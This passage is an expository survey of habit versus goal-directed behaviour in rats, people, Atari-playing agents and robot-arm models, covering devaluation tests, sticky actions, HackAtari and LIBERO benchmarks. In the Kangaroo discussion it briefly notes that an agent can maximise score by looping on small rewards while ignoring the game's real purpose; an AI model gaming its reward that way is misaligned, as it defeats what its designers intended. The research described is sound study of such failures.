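The learner from the first section that remembered where a starting point eventually leads, but not the steps on the way, falls between these extremes. It uses a successor representation, which stores, for each situation, how often the agent expects to visit every other situation in future, with later visits given less weight. The agent keeps the worth of each situation in a separate list. To value an action, it multiplies the expected visits to each situation by that situation's worth and adds up the results.

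In an invented example, a lever opens the left room, which contains pellets worth 10, and a chain opens the right room, which contains sugar water worth 4. Each further step into the future makes a visit count 0.9 times as much. The food comes one step after the room, so the lever is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the chain is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

The experimenter can now make the pellets worthless, or swap the foods and put the rat directly into each room so that it learns what the rooms contain without using the lever or chain. Each cell of the table lists the values the agent assigns to the lever and the chain, in that order, before it tries either again.

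| What the agent stores | After training | Pellets worthless | Foods swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value for each action | 9 and 3.6 | 9 and 3.6 | 9 and 3.6 |
| Successor representation | 9 and 3.6 | 0 and 3.6 | 9 and 3.6 |
| Full model | 9 and 3.6 | 0 and 3.6 | 3.6 and 9 |

The chain is the better choice after either change. The agent with a successor representation switches to it when the pellets lose their value, because it only has to change one entry in its list. When the foods swap rooms, it keeps choosing the lever because it still expects the lever to lead to pellets. It would have to press the lever, probably several times, to correct that expectation. Outcome devaluation therefore can't distinguish a successor representation from a full model, but a test that changes where actions lead can.

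### When the food comes anyway

One such test is contingency degradation, in which the reward keeps its value but no longer depends on the action. Suppose a rat has a 10% chance of receiving a pellet in each second that it presses the lever and no chance in other seconds. The experimenter then adds free pellets until the chance is 10% in every second, whether or not the rat presses. This reduces the difference in the chance of food between pressing and not pressing from 10 percentage points to 0. A goal-directed rat can now stop pressing to save effort, but a rat acting from habit may continue because food still follows some of its presses.

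The result is harder to interpret than a devaluation test's. The rat can discover the change only by experiencing it, so the experimenter can't withhold food throughout. A learner with stored values will also adapt eventually, as the value of doing nothing rises to match that of pressing. The two kinds of agent then differ mostly in how quickly they adapt.

A drop in responding may also be temporary. Epstein (1980), in *Resurgence of Responding after Cessation of Response Independent Reinforcement*, gave pigeons food regardless of whether they pecked, and they pecked less. When he stopped the food, each bird went back to nearly 200 pecks a minute, then slowed again in later sessions. The free food had suppressed the pecking without removing the tendency to peck. A test that ended before the free food stopped would have missed this.

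In a harsher version, the action prevents the reward, so an agent that keeps acting loses food it would otherwise have received. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes this version and reports that it didn't reveal habits in people. Outcome devaluation has had similar trouble detecting them.

### Five failures with people

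Until 2018, only one published experiment had shown that overtraining makes people insensitive to devaluation. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group didn't.

In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five attempts to produce this effect. The last two were replications of the 2009 study.

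| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | Devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue | disconnecting one electrode |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue | removing one earpiece |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue | announcing that some coins now cost points |
| Earning snacks (New York) | 64 | 2 sessions | 12 sessions | eating one snack until full |
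| Earning snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 session | 6 sessions | eating one snack until full |

Longer training didn't reliably make people less sensitive in any of the five experiments. In the shock experiment, responses to the harmless cue fell by an average of 74%, compared with 2% for the cue that still signalled a shock, and the amount of training made no significant difference. In New York, the three-day group had pressed the keys an average of 8,642 times and the one-day group 1,897 times, but both cut back on the snack they had just filled up on. The noise experiment had the least clear result, a hint of an effect that didn't grow consistently with training.

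Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to keep responding for devalued outcomes, and one explanation is that they form habits too easily. Since even heavy training didn't produce habits in these tasks, de Wit and colleagues consider it more likely that the patients have trouble with goal-directed control.

Two later groups, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of overtraining in the snack task. Most of their participants didn't adjust to the devaluation even after just one day of training. Both groups argued instead that the task creates habits so quickly that two more days add little.

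Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of those people still wanted the snack, since someone who is full can sensibly earn crisps for later. So they replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money, then announced that one of the two would now cost money. Among 107 people, overtraining again had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation. A cluster analysis classified 71 of them as sensitive, including 56% of the briefly trained and 77% of the overtrained, the opposite of what we would expect if practice created habits.

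People who still liked the devalued picture adjusted their behaviour less. The correlation was 0.32, and reanalysis of the two earlier datasets gave 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are modest, so incomplete devaluation probably explains only some of the apparent habits.

Perhaps people do form habits in the laboratory but override them when they have time to think. In experiments that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite, participants gave the old, overtrained response when they had to respond very quickly but chose correctly when they had more time. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after a single session of about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude roughly half of the participants in one experiment and 30% in another.

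Practice in daily life may induce habits better than practice in the laboratory. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a game on participants' phones in which longer training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation. The most engaged players collected more rewards but were more likely to remain goal-directed. Like the results from the children who could choose between butterflies, this suggests that both the way an agent practises and the amount of practice matter.

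### Devaluing a machine's reward

In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber proposed running the test on agents built from language models. Two identical copies of an agent would learn which responses earn rewards, but one would train for much longer than the other. The experimenter would then devalue the reward through either a silent phase or an announcement, both described in the first section.

The two methods test different things. If the agent has to repeat the trained action during the silent phase to discover that the reward is gone, it can relearn the action's value. To match the rat experiment, it would need to encounter the worthless reward without performing the action, as the rats became ill away from the lever. Telling the agent that the reward is gone avoids this problem, but the test then partly measures how well the agent reads. An agent could stop because it follows instructions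 well, or continue because it overlooked a sentence.

If the agent persists anyway, Schulz and Scheuber want to distinguish two explanations, which they take from the debate about obsessive-compulsive disorder. Either the agent has a poor record of which response earns which reward, or the link from cue to response is too strong. If the record is poor, the agent should persist after both brief and long training, and do badly when asked what each response earns. If the link is too strong, the agent should persist only after long training and still know what each response earns. It should also become sensitive to the reward's value again if the experimenter disables the part of the network that links cue to response. This last test is the most informative of the three, but it requires a network in which researchers can find such a part.

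Schulz and Scheuber also list explanations that don't involve a humanlike process. The most serious is that a language model whose pretraining data includes many descriptions of overtrained rats might persist because that is how such stories continue. They would check this with a "told copy", which is the same model given a written account of the training instead of the training itself. If the told copy also persists, the training may have added nothing that a description couldn't.

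Other items on their list are more mundane:

- The model may be playing a character that it learned from text.
- It may favour an answer because of its position among the options.
- It may have memorised a published version of the test.
- It may respond only to the wording used in training.
- Long training may have damaged its abilities in general, or made any further learning harder.

The last of these matters most when comparing brief and long training, because a damaged agent would also fail to adjust. To check for damage, researchers can test the agent's ability on unrelated tasks.

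Schulz and Scheuber give no results for this design. They audited 43 published studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them. Only three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and those concerned disorganised speech, depression and learned helplessness. The audit didn't search for devaluation experiments, so it doesn't show how many researchers have run one on an artificial agent. The result can be calculated for a simple program with stored values, but a large trained network may combine stored and computed values in ways that nobody designed, so someone has to run the test.

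The closest experiment they describe, one of their own, varied whether rewards depended on the model's actions, not how much the rewards were worth. It used sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. The models were therefore affected by whether their actions had mattered, but the experiment did not test whether they would persist with an old action that had stopped working.

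## Game-playing agents that replay a memorised sequence

A rat never meets exactly the same situation twice, so a fixed series of muscle movements wouldn't serve it for long. But a computer game can repeat itself exactly, and for several years games did so in the Arcade Learning Environment, then the most popular test for game-playing programs. It lets a program play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. The program receives the screen images, chooses joystick actions and tries to raise its score.

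*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains why this setup rewarded memorisation. The console had no source of randomness, so every game began in the same state and the same actions always led to the same result. A program could earn a high score by memorising one good series of actions and ignoring the screen, much as policy A does in the corridor.

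### A program that only remembers

Some of these researchers had built a program called the Brute to exploit this. It stores the games it has played as a tree, in which each point represents one exact history of actions and screens. Without randomness, trying an action once at a given point shows what it leads to. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to calculate the best score it can reach from each point. It then follows the best path it has found, occasionally taking a random action in case a better path exists.

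Suppose the Brute's best game so far earned 500 points. It replays that game, and near the end a random button press destroys one more enemy, raising the total to 520. The longer path becomes the new best, and the Brute replays that one from then on. It never learns that hitting enemies earns points. If the same enemy appeared slightly further left, the tree would contain nothing about this new history.

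Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2015 that the Brute, which replays a memorised sequence of actions, beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues later compared it with DQN, a neural network that learns to estimate how much future score each action will bring, given the last few screens. After the same amount of practice, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders.

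The Brute did badly in Freeway, where a chicken earns a point each time it crosses a busy road. It averaged 1.1 crossings, while DQN averaged 32.2. Random presses presumably almost never take the chicken all the way across, so the Brute had few scoring sequences to improve on. A good fixed sequence may exist even if a simple search can't find it.

### Making the joystick stick

Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At each step, the environment sometimes ignores the agent's new choice and executes the previous action again:

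- executed action at step t = the action the agent chose, with probability 1 − s
- executed action at step t = the action executed at step t − 1, with probability s

With the stickiness s set to 0.25, an agent's new action takes effect at once 75% of the time. It takes effect one frame late about 19% of the time (0.25 × 0.75) and two frames late about 5% of the time. Most programs choose an action only every fourth frame, so a choice has a 1 in 256 chance (0.25⁴) of having no effect.

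These delays matter little to an agent that watches the screen, but they add up for one that replays a sequence. The chance that ten changes of action all take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰, about 6%. After the first delay, the character is slightly out of position, and nothing in the sequence corrects the error. The Brute records the screens, but only as part of an exact history, and with sticky actions a long history hardly ever recurs.

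The table shows average scores over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

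Adding randomness to Asterix cut the Brute's score by 96% and DQN's by 11%. Without randomness, the Brute scored higher than DQN.

Researchers had already tried to prevent memorisation by making the agent wait a random number of steps at the start of each game. This is a weaker remedy because everything after the wait is as predictable as before. If the wait can last from 0 to 30 steps, there are only 31 possible openings, and a program with enough memory can store a good sequence for each. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under this rule, and that the wait has no effect in Freeway. Starting each game from a random point in a person's recorded play has the same weakness.

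Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would keep the whole game unpredictable, but it can penalise a careful player. In Q*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, one wrong move near the edge loses a life. With sticky actions, an agent can stop pressing before it lands near the edge, and its last move will probably not continue long enough to carry it off the pyramid.

Sticky actions can't disturb one kind of fixed sequence, in which the agent always chooses the same action, because repeating the previous action changes nothing. At least one trained network played this way.

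### Two networks that ignored the screen

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, studied recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The memory is a long list of continuously varying numbers, so it is hard to tell what it does. The researchers converted each network into a state machine, a small diagram of internal states in which each state sets an action and each observation determines the next state.

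They first trained two additional networks to compress the memory and the screen information into short codes, in which each unit can only be −1, 0 or +1. They inserted these into the original network, so that both kinds of information had to pass through the codes. Then they ran the network on the game, recorded which code followed which, and merged states and observations whose differences did not affect its behaviour. If all observations merge into one, the screen content never affects the next action.

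The method was tested on artificial tasks with known answers. In one, the observations contained no useful information and the agent had to count steps. The method correctly produced a machine with one observation and ten states.

They then applied it to six Atari games without sticky actions. The Freeway machine had one state and one observation, and it pressed "up" at every step. It scored 21 points, compared with 30.3 for a published DQN agent, so responding to the cars would have improved its score. The Bowling machine also had only one observation. It played a fixed opening and then repeated a cycle of actions, scoring 60, well above DQN's 42.4.

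Anyone could have discovered the Freeway policy by listing its actions. The Bowling policy is a better reason to look inside a network, since Koul and colleagues say that its fixed structure wasn't obvious from watching it play. An agent that repeats a good throw looks much the same whether or not its actions depend on the pins.

Translating a network into a state machine doesn't always preserve its behaviour. In Freeway and Bowling, the translations matched the original networks' scores. But in Breakout, where the player clears a wall of bricks with a ball, the original network scored 773 and its best translation scored 423. The player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first wall, and the translated version never pressed it. A state machine can therefore miss something that the network does only rarely.

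Unlike the Bowling network, the Pong network reacted only to the current screen and made no real use of its memory. Pong is a simple table-tennis game with two paddles and a ball, and the network won it 21–0. Its smallest machine had three states and ten observations, and each observation led to the same action whatever had come before. Koul and colleagues had not worked out what the ten observations stood for. The observations could have encoded the position of the ball, or of something that moves with it.

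### Easier games, lower scores

In Pong, the game's program moves the opponent's paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. An agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, and in ordinary play the estimate is good enough to win.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do this by holding the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. The game's code is proprietary, so the researchers overwrote values in the console's memory while the game was running. The change should make the game easier, if anything, because the opponent is often out of position when the ball comes back. An agent that tracked the ball would do no worse, but DQN went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15.

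The change to Pong belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 such variations. Blüml and colleagues tested six types of agent, all with the screen image as their only input, on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play, with the usual sticky-action probability of 0.25. They were not trained further on the variations.

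People also played 15 of the games. The final analysis included 128 participants, who each played one game. They practised the original version for 10 to 15 minutes, then played two recorded 15-minute rounds, the first on the original and the second on the changed version. They earned a bonus for high scores in both rounds.

The table gives scores before and after some of the changes. PPO and IMPALA are two other learning methods. PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, and IMPALA collects experience from many games at once.

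| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
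| Boxing: player's boxer coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Raw scores aren't comparable between games, or even between two versions of a game, because a change can make points easier to get by accident. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the score of random play from each result:

change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] ÷ (old score − old random score)

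Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. DQN's lead over random play fell by 86%, from 39.6 points to 5.6. IMPALA's lead fell by 10%, and people's rose by about 55%. With sticky actions, the Brute's score in Space Invaders fell to roughly 140 to 150 points, which is about what random play earns.

Across the 15 games, people improved in 13, did slightly worse in one and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half of its score in 10 games, and the other screen-based agents did even worse. But IMPALA's average over all the variations was still higher than that of professional game testers on the original games. IMPALA differed from the other agents in both its network and its training method, so this comparison can't show which helped.

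The other exception was SCoBots, agents that receive a list of objects and their properties instead of raw images and choose actions with a decision tree. They lost about 20% overall, and less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

Some agents did better after a change to the game. DQN's score in the shooting game StarGunner nearly quadrupled when the flying enemies stopped moving.

### Why sticky actions didn't prevent this

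Sticky actions disturb the connection between the action an agent chooses and the one that takes effect, but not the connections between objects on the screen. In Pong, the opponent's paddle still followed the ball throughout training, so an agent that relied on the paddle got as much reward as one that relied on the ball. The agent that relied on the paddle could also recover from a delayed action, because it checked the paddle's position again at every step.

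Like policy B in the corridor, such an agent is closed-loop but responds to something that merely coincided with the goal in training, which researchers call relying on a shortcut. The Pong agent's actions vary with what it sees, so strictly speaking it isn't running a rigid routine, but it doesn't respond to the ball's position when the paddle is somewhere else.

When all the cars in Freeway are stopped, an agent that only pressed "up" should cross without trouble. DQN scored nothing, probably because its decisions to move depended on how the cars were moving. This is a different problem from replaying a fixed sequence, which would have been more robust here than the agent's use of its observations.

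Inspecting the network can be misleading. A common technique marks the parts of the image that most affect an agent's choice. In Pong, it highlights the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a player who understands the game. This shows that the opponent's paddle matters to the agent, but not how the agent uses it. Koul and colleagues could rule out any use of the screen in Bowling, but finding out which feature an agent relies on usually requires moving that feature independently of the others.

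It also matters that the change made the game easier. If the researchers had made the ball faster, every player would have done worse, including one that tracked the ball perfectly, so a lower score would have been hard to interpret. Freezing the opponent should help an agent that tracks the ball and hurt one that relies on the opponent's paddle, so the two explanations predict opposite changes in score.

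Not every variation in the study is obviously easier than the original game. In a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, people's lead over random play also fell, by 37%. Blüml and colleagues suggest that participants were tired, or had memorised a safe route that didn't work in the new maze. PPO's lead fell much more, by 98%, but here the difference between people and the agent is one of degree.

### Were the changed games fair?

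For some of the colour changes, the agents probably failed because the images were unfamiliar, in which case the failures are not evidence about their strategies. When the researchers coloured the boxer red, ordinary PPO's score fell from 99 to −1. A version of PPO that received only the silhouettes of the objects scored 96 before and after the change. Its tactics worked equally well against the same opponent, so the ordinary agent's failure here seems to be one of perception.

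Unfamiliar images can't explain every drop in score, though. Colouring all the bricks in Breakout red didn't lower PPO's score, while colouring the ball and the paddle red cut it from 391 to 4. The silhouette version of PPO, which is unaffected by colour, went from 33 crossings to none when the cars in Freeway stopped.

An ability check would help show whether the agents could have played the changed games at all. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test. It compares PPO agents trained on the original games with others trained directly on the variations, testing both on the variations. In Pong with the frozen opponent, agents trained on the original game scored −12.6 and those trained on the variation scored 18.1. In a version of Boxing that allows punches with only one arm, the scores were 1.9 and 82.2. The same kind of network can therefore learn these games,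 but because the successful agents were newly trained, the results don't show that the original ones had the necessary skills and failed to use them.

In Kangaroo, even agents trained on the version without enemies scored zero. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys. Without monkeys, an agent may never come across a reward from which to learn the climb, so the zeros are poor evidence of rigidity. They fit better with an earlier warning from Machado and colleagues that an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop, ignoring what people would regard as the point of the game.

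The comparison with people has other problems. People already know that a stopped car won't run anyone over, whereas the agents' only experience of cars comes from Freeway. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the changed game, unlike the agents. Finally, everyone played the original game first, so some of their improvement may reflect practice, and no control group played the original twice.

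Only about eight or nine people played each game. In Pong, the range of uncertainty for their score was −18 to −10 before the change and −17 to −6 after it, so the improvement could be chance. The players were also beginners who scored far below the agents before the change. In Space Invaders, DQN lost 91% of its lead over random play after the shields moved three pixels, but it still outscored the human players.

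These objections weaken the conclusion in the study's title more than the finding about shortcuts. The human results mainly help confirm that most of the changed games were no harder. The evidence that DQN relied on the opponent's paddle doesn't depend on them, because it comes from DQN's own scores before and after the change. All of these agents were fairly small networks that had learned a single game from scratch, so the size of the drops shouldn't be taken as typical of AI systems in general.

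### When a fixed sequence is enough

The Brute failed once its world became unpredictable, but an open-loop policy can be the better choice when the world is predictable. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2024) gives the example of swinging a pendulum up until it stands on end. A fixed sequence of pushes does this perfectly if nothing disturbs the pendulum.

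A controller that replays a fixed sequence of actions needs no sensors, so it is cheaper and can act faster than one that has to wait for measurements. It is also easier to learn. A task of 100 steps requires only 100 actions, while a closed-loop policy needs an action for every state the system might reach. Eberhard and colleagues improve the sequence by running it, observing the states it passes through, and working backwards to estimate how a small change in each action would affect the final result. They then adjust all the actions slightly and repeat. The method needs observations only during training. Some robots combine the two approaches by executing a short block of actions before taking new measurements.

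A repetitive sequence doesn't have to be open-loop. Someone who is watching the ground still walks by repeating much the same movements. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) rewarded simulated walkers and other bodies for action sequences that a file-compression program could shorten, which favours repetition. These agents still took in an observation at every step. They learned faster than agents trained with a standard method in most of eight tasks, and also earned more reward on average when the researchers added noise to the observations.

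Recording an agent's actions and replaying them blindly can test whether a task requires observations. Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, did this with a cylinder in a tabletop water channel. A learning program controlled the cylinder's rotation to either increase or reduce its drag. During training, the program received a detailed map of the flow. The researchers later let the water settle for a minute, then replayed the program's recorded commands without any observations.

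| Task | Live control | Replayed commands | Trained without the flow map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase drag | 25.5% | 23.2% | 1.8% |
| Reduce drag | 32.4% | 32.1% | 31.4% |

Replay worked almost as well as live control, even though the flow is chaotic. The score was an average over a minute, so a slight mismatch between the replayed actions and the water's motion probably affected it little, whereas one mistimed action in an Atari game can lose the agent a life.

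The last column shows that an agent may need observations to find a sequence that it can later replay without them. Without the flow map, the agent didn't learn to increase the drag in any of the ten training runs. Rotating the cylinder usually lowers drag at first, even when the rotation later raises it. For an agent that sees only the drag, early rewards therefore encourage rotation if the task is to reduce drag and discourage it if the task is to increase drag.

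The close match between live control and replay also doesn't show that the live policy ignored the flow. The policy may have made corrections that had little effect on the average in calm conditions. Terpin and D'Andrea have not yet tested replay with a disturbed wake, altered timing or a different flow speed, where such corrections would matter more.

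## Robot arms that reach for an object that has been moved

The game-playing agents learned by trial and error, but most robot arms learn by imitation. In this method, called behavioural cloning, a person steers the arm through a task many times, and a network learns to predict the person's movements from the camera recordings. A vision-language-action model is a network of this kind that also takes a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". It usually starts as a model that has already learned to relate pictures to text. Developers hope this knowledge will help it handle objects and requests that the demonstrations don't cover.

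The most common test of these models is LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Researchers usually report results on four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and by 2025 several models succeeded in more than 90% of trials. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that such scores prove little about how a model handles changes, because each test has the same instruction, objects and goal as a training task. The objects also start in almost the same places, with differences too small for a viewer to notice.

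### Grasping at an empty spot

Zhou and colleagues built a harder version that changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings, one at a time. When objects traded places, two well-known models, OpenVLA and pi-0, scored 0%. The newer pi-0.5 did best on the Goal tasks, with 38%. Scores also fell to nearly zero when the task changed, although a flaw in the test software, discussed below, makes those scores unreliable.

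In the salad dressing task, when the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm still reached for where the bottle normally stood and closed its gripper on nothing. The goose, by contrast, had an egg in view when she started her pull. The arm also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx".

These are single illustrations, not counted trials, and the last one is hard to interpret because "xxx" has no correct response. Naming a different object that is also on the table is a more informative test. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this, for example by changing "alphabet soup" to "tomato sauce" in both the instruction and the goal. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arms tended to carry on with the original object. OpenVLA-OFT, a retuned version of OpenVLA, did about as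 well on the Object tasks with a blank instruction as with the original one.

When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras, success collapsed, so the arms did use what they saw. Several models also coped well with extra objects on the table, but did much worse when the target object was moved.

Other results from the same study are weaker evidence of routines. Pi-0's success rate fell from 94% to 16% when the camera moved, and to 7% when the arm started in a different pose. The network may simply have failed to interpret an unfamiliar view, as with the red boxer in the Atari experiments.

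### Following the scene or following the words

An arm may return to an object's old position because the familiar scene triggers the movement that went with it in training, or because the object's name triggers a movement to wherever that object used to be. Swapping two objects doesn't distinguish these explanations, because the arm might reach for the same spot in either case. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore added a test in which they kept the scene the same but requested a different object, and recorded where the gripper first closed.

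| What guides the arm | Objects swapped, same request | Same scene, new request |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | the requested object's old place | the place the arm went to in that scene in training |
| The object's name | the requested object's old place | the place where the newly requested object stood in its own training task |
| The object's current position | the requested object | the requested object |

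Three of the six models tested, including OpenVLA-OFT, reached for a place based on the scene. Pi-0, a variant of it and usually pi-0.5 used the object's name in the instruction to select a remembered place. Only pi-0.5 reached moved objects with any regularity, in 42 of 200 trials.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou et al., 2026) classified what pi-0.5 did in 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions. In 52% of trials, it repeated the task it had learned for the original situation, and in 15% it performed some other task from its training. In 27%, the arm did what the change required or came close. Another 4% ended in movements with no recognisable plan.

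The arm can use its cameras and still reach for the wrong object. When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects and then shifted them, the arm went to the exact position of whichever object now stood near the target's old place, in all nine trials. The arm was therefore not replaying fixed coordinates. Its behaviour resembles Lorenz's account of the goose, in which a cue selects the main movement and the senses steer it. The arm's steering is closed-loop, but it steers towards the wrong object because the cue it relies on no longer identifies the right one.

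Chen and colleagues also changed the cue inside the network. While the arm worked on one task, they kept replacing the internal state that guides its actions with the state computed for another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of the 200 control trials. It never completed the other task, perhaps because the replacement state also contained an outdated view of the scene.

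### Was the skill missing?

An arm that goes to the wrong place may be unable to find the right one. Zhang and colleagues tested this in pi-0.5 by blocking connections inside the network. The instruction can affect the arm's movements by two routes. On the image route, the network links the object's name to a region of the camera image, and the part of the network that produces movements then reads the image. On the direct route, the part that produces movements reads the instruction itself.

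With nothing blocked, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. This is fewer than the 42 above because it excludes two tasks in which the object was moved to where another task's target usually stood, so a memorised reach could have hit it by accident. Blocking the image route reduced the number to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the arm reached its target in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct route blocked. The network was therefore using the object's real position, but the direct route usually outweighed it.

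The researchers then adjusted the strength of the two routes while the arm was moving. They measured each route's effect as the difference between the movement predicted with the route open and with it blocked, and combined them as follows:

adjusted movement = original movement + 5 × effect of the image route − effect of the direct route

Across the Object tasks with swapped positions, the arm now went to the right object in 52.6% of trials, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. With the milk carton, correct reaches rose from 0 to 46 in 50 trials. This is a stronger test of ability than the one for the Atari agents, because the same network succeeded without further training, whereas the Atari test used new agents that researchers had trained on the changed games.

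The adjustment didn't help with the barbecue sauce. The network's attention hardly distinguished that bottle from the other objects when the instruction named it, so the arm may really have lacked the ability. In pi-0, blocking either route produced no correct reaches. So two arms that miss in the same way can fail for different reasons.

### Why the demonstrations allow it

As in the corridor, when all the demonstrations share one layout, a robot arm can match them either by memorising a movement or by searching for the object. Adding more demonstrations with that layout doesn't help. Chen and colleagues trained on between 25% and 100% of the original data, and at every amount, success with swapped objects or changed tasks was at least 34 percentage points lower than in the familiar setting.

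The instruction is often redundant too. In LIBERO, each scene outside the Goal group goes with one task, so a network can select the right movement from the scene alone. In the Goal group, ten tasks share a scene and the network needs the instruction, but only to select one of ten learned movements.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, point to another imbalance. A demonstration with 200 camera frames provides 200 image-action pairs but only one sentence. They argue that this encourages a network to rely on the images and ignore the language. This would explain why the three models followed the scene, but not why the pi models went to a remembered place for whichever object the instruction named.

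Imitation learners that receive a record of recent events can also learn to repeat their previous action. De Haan and colleagues described this behavior in 2019, followed by Wen and colleagues in 2020, and it became known as the copycat problem. If a demonstrator changes the arm's motion at only 1 step in 50, copying the last action is right 98% of the time, but an arm that starts at rest and copies its last action will never move.

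Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, found signs that the problem persists even with unlimited data. They wrote a program that moves a simulated arm much as a person would, with smooth, varied motions and occasional mistakes, and used it to generate new demonstrations throughout training. Networks that also received the previous 24 steps predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately but completed the task less often. This could be due to copying, or to the longer record giving the network more chances to encounter something unfamiliar.

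### Rearranging the training scenes

If the demonstrations allow the shortcut, the obvious remedy is to vary them so that it stops working. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) did this on a large scale. Singh and Kanjilal cut LIBERO's demonstrations into phases, such as approaching and grasping, and preserved the gripper's motion relative to the object in each phase. They could then move and rotate the objects at random, or transfer the task to another room or table, and calculate the matching arm movement. They ran every new version in the simulator and kept the ones that succeeded, giving them 132,610 training examples. They also had a language model write 20 paraphrases of each instruction.

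Singh and Kanjilal's model, RageVLA, has a separate component that finds the objects in the image and passes a list of their positions to the part that controls the arm. When objects swapped places, RageVLA succeeded in 94% of trials on the Object tasks and in 36 to 53% on the other three groups of tasks. Singh and Kanjilal also tested both RageVLA and pi-0.5 on scenes where the target had moved a set distance. The table gives success rates for movement along one axis of the tabletop, with 200 trials per cell.

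| Distance moved | RageVLA | pi-0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 96.5% | 100% |
| 7 cm | 98.0% | 91.0% |
| 14 cm | 88.0% | 59.5% |
| 21 cm | 90.5% | 39.5% |
| 28 cm | 86.5% | 10.5% |
| 35 cm | 44.5% | 0% |

When the object was moved 35 cm, it was beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. RageVLA succeeded in 83% of the remaining trials, so unreachable objects accounted for most of its apparent collapse in performance. It did worse when the object was moved along the other axis, succeeding in 49.5% of trials at 28 cm.

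High scores in new layouts could still come from a very large stock of memorised movements. To test this, Singh and Kanjilal left the camera images alone but shuffled the controller's list of object positions, so that each object was listed at another object's position. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5% in LIBERO's original layouts and from 96.5% to 3% in layouts with swapped objects. In the original layouts, a controller replaying a memorised movement would have kept succeeding, because every object was in its usual place.

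Removing the list did not lower the success rate in the original layouts and lowered it to 69% in the swapped ones. The controller can therefore often find the target from its other inputs, but it follows the list when it has one, even if the list is wrong.

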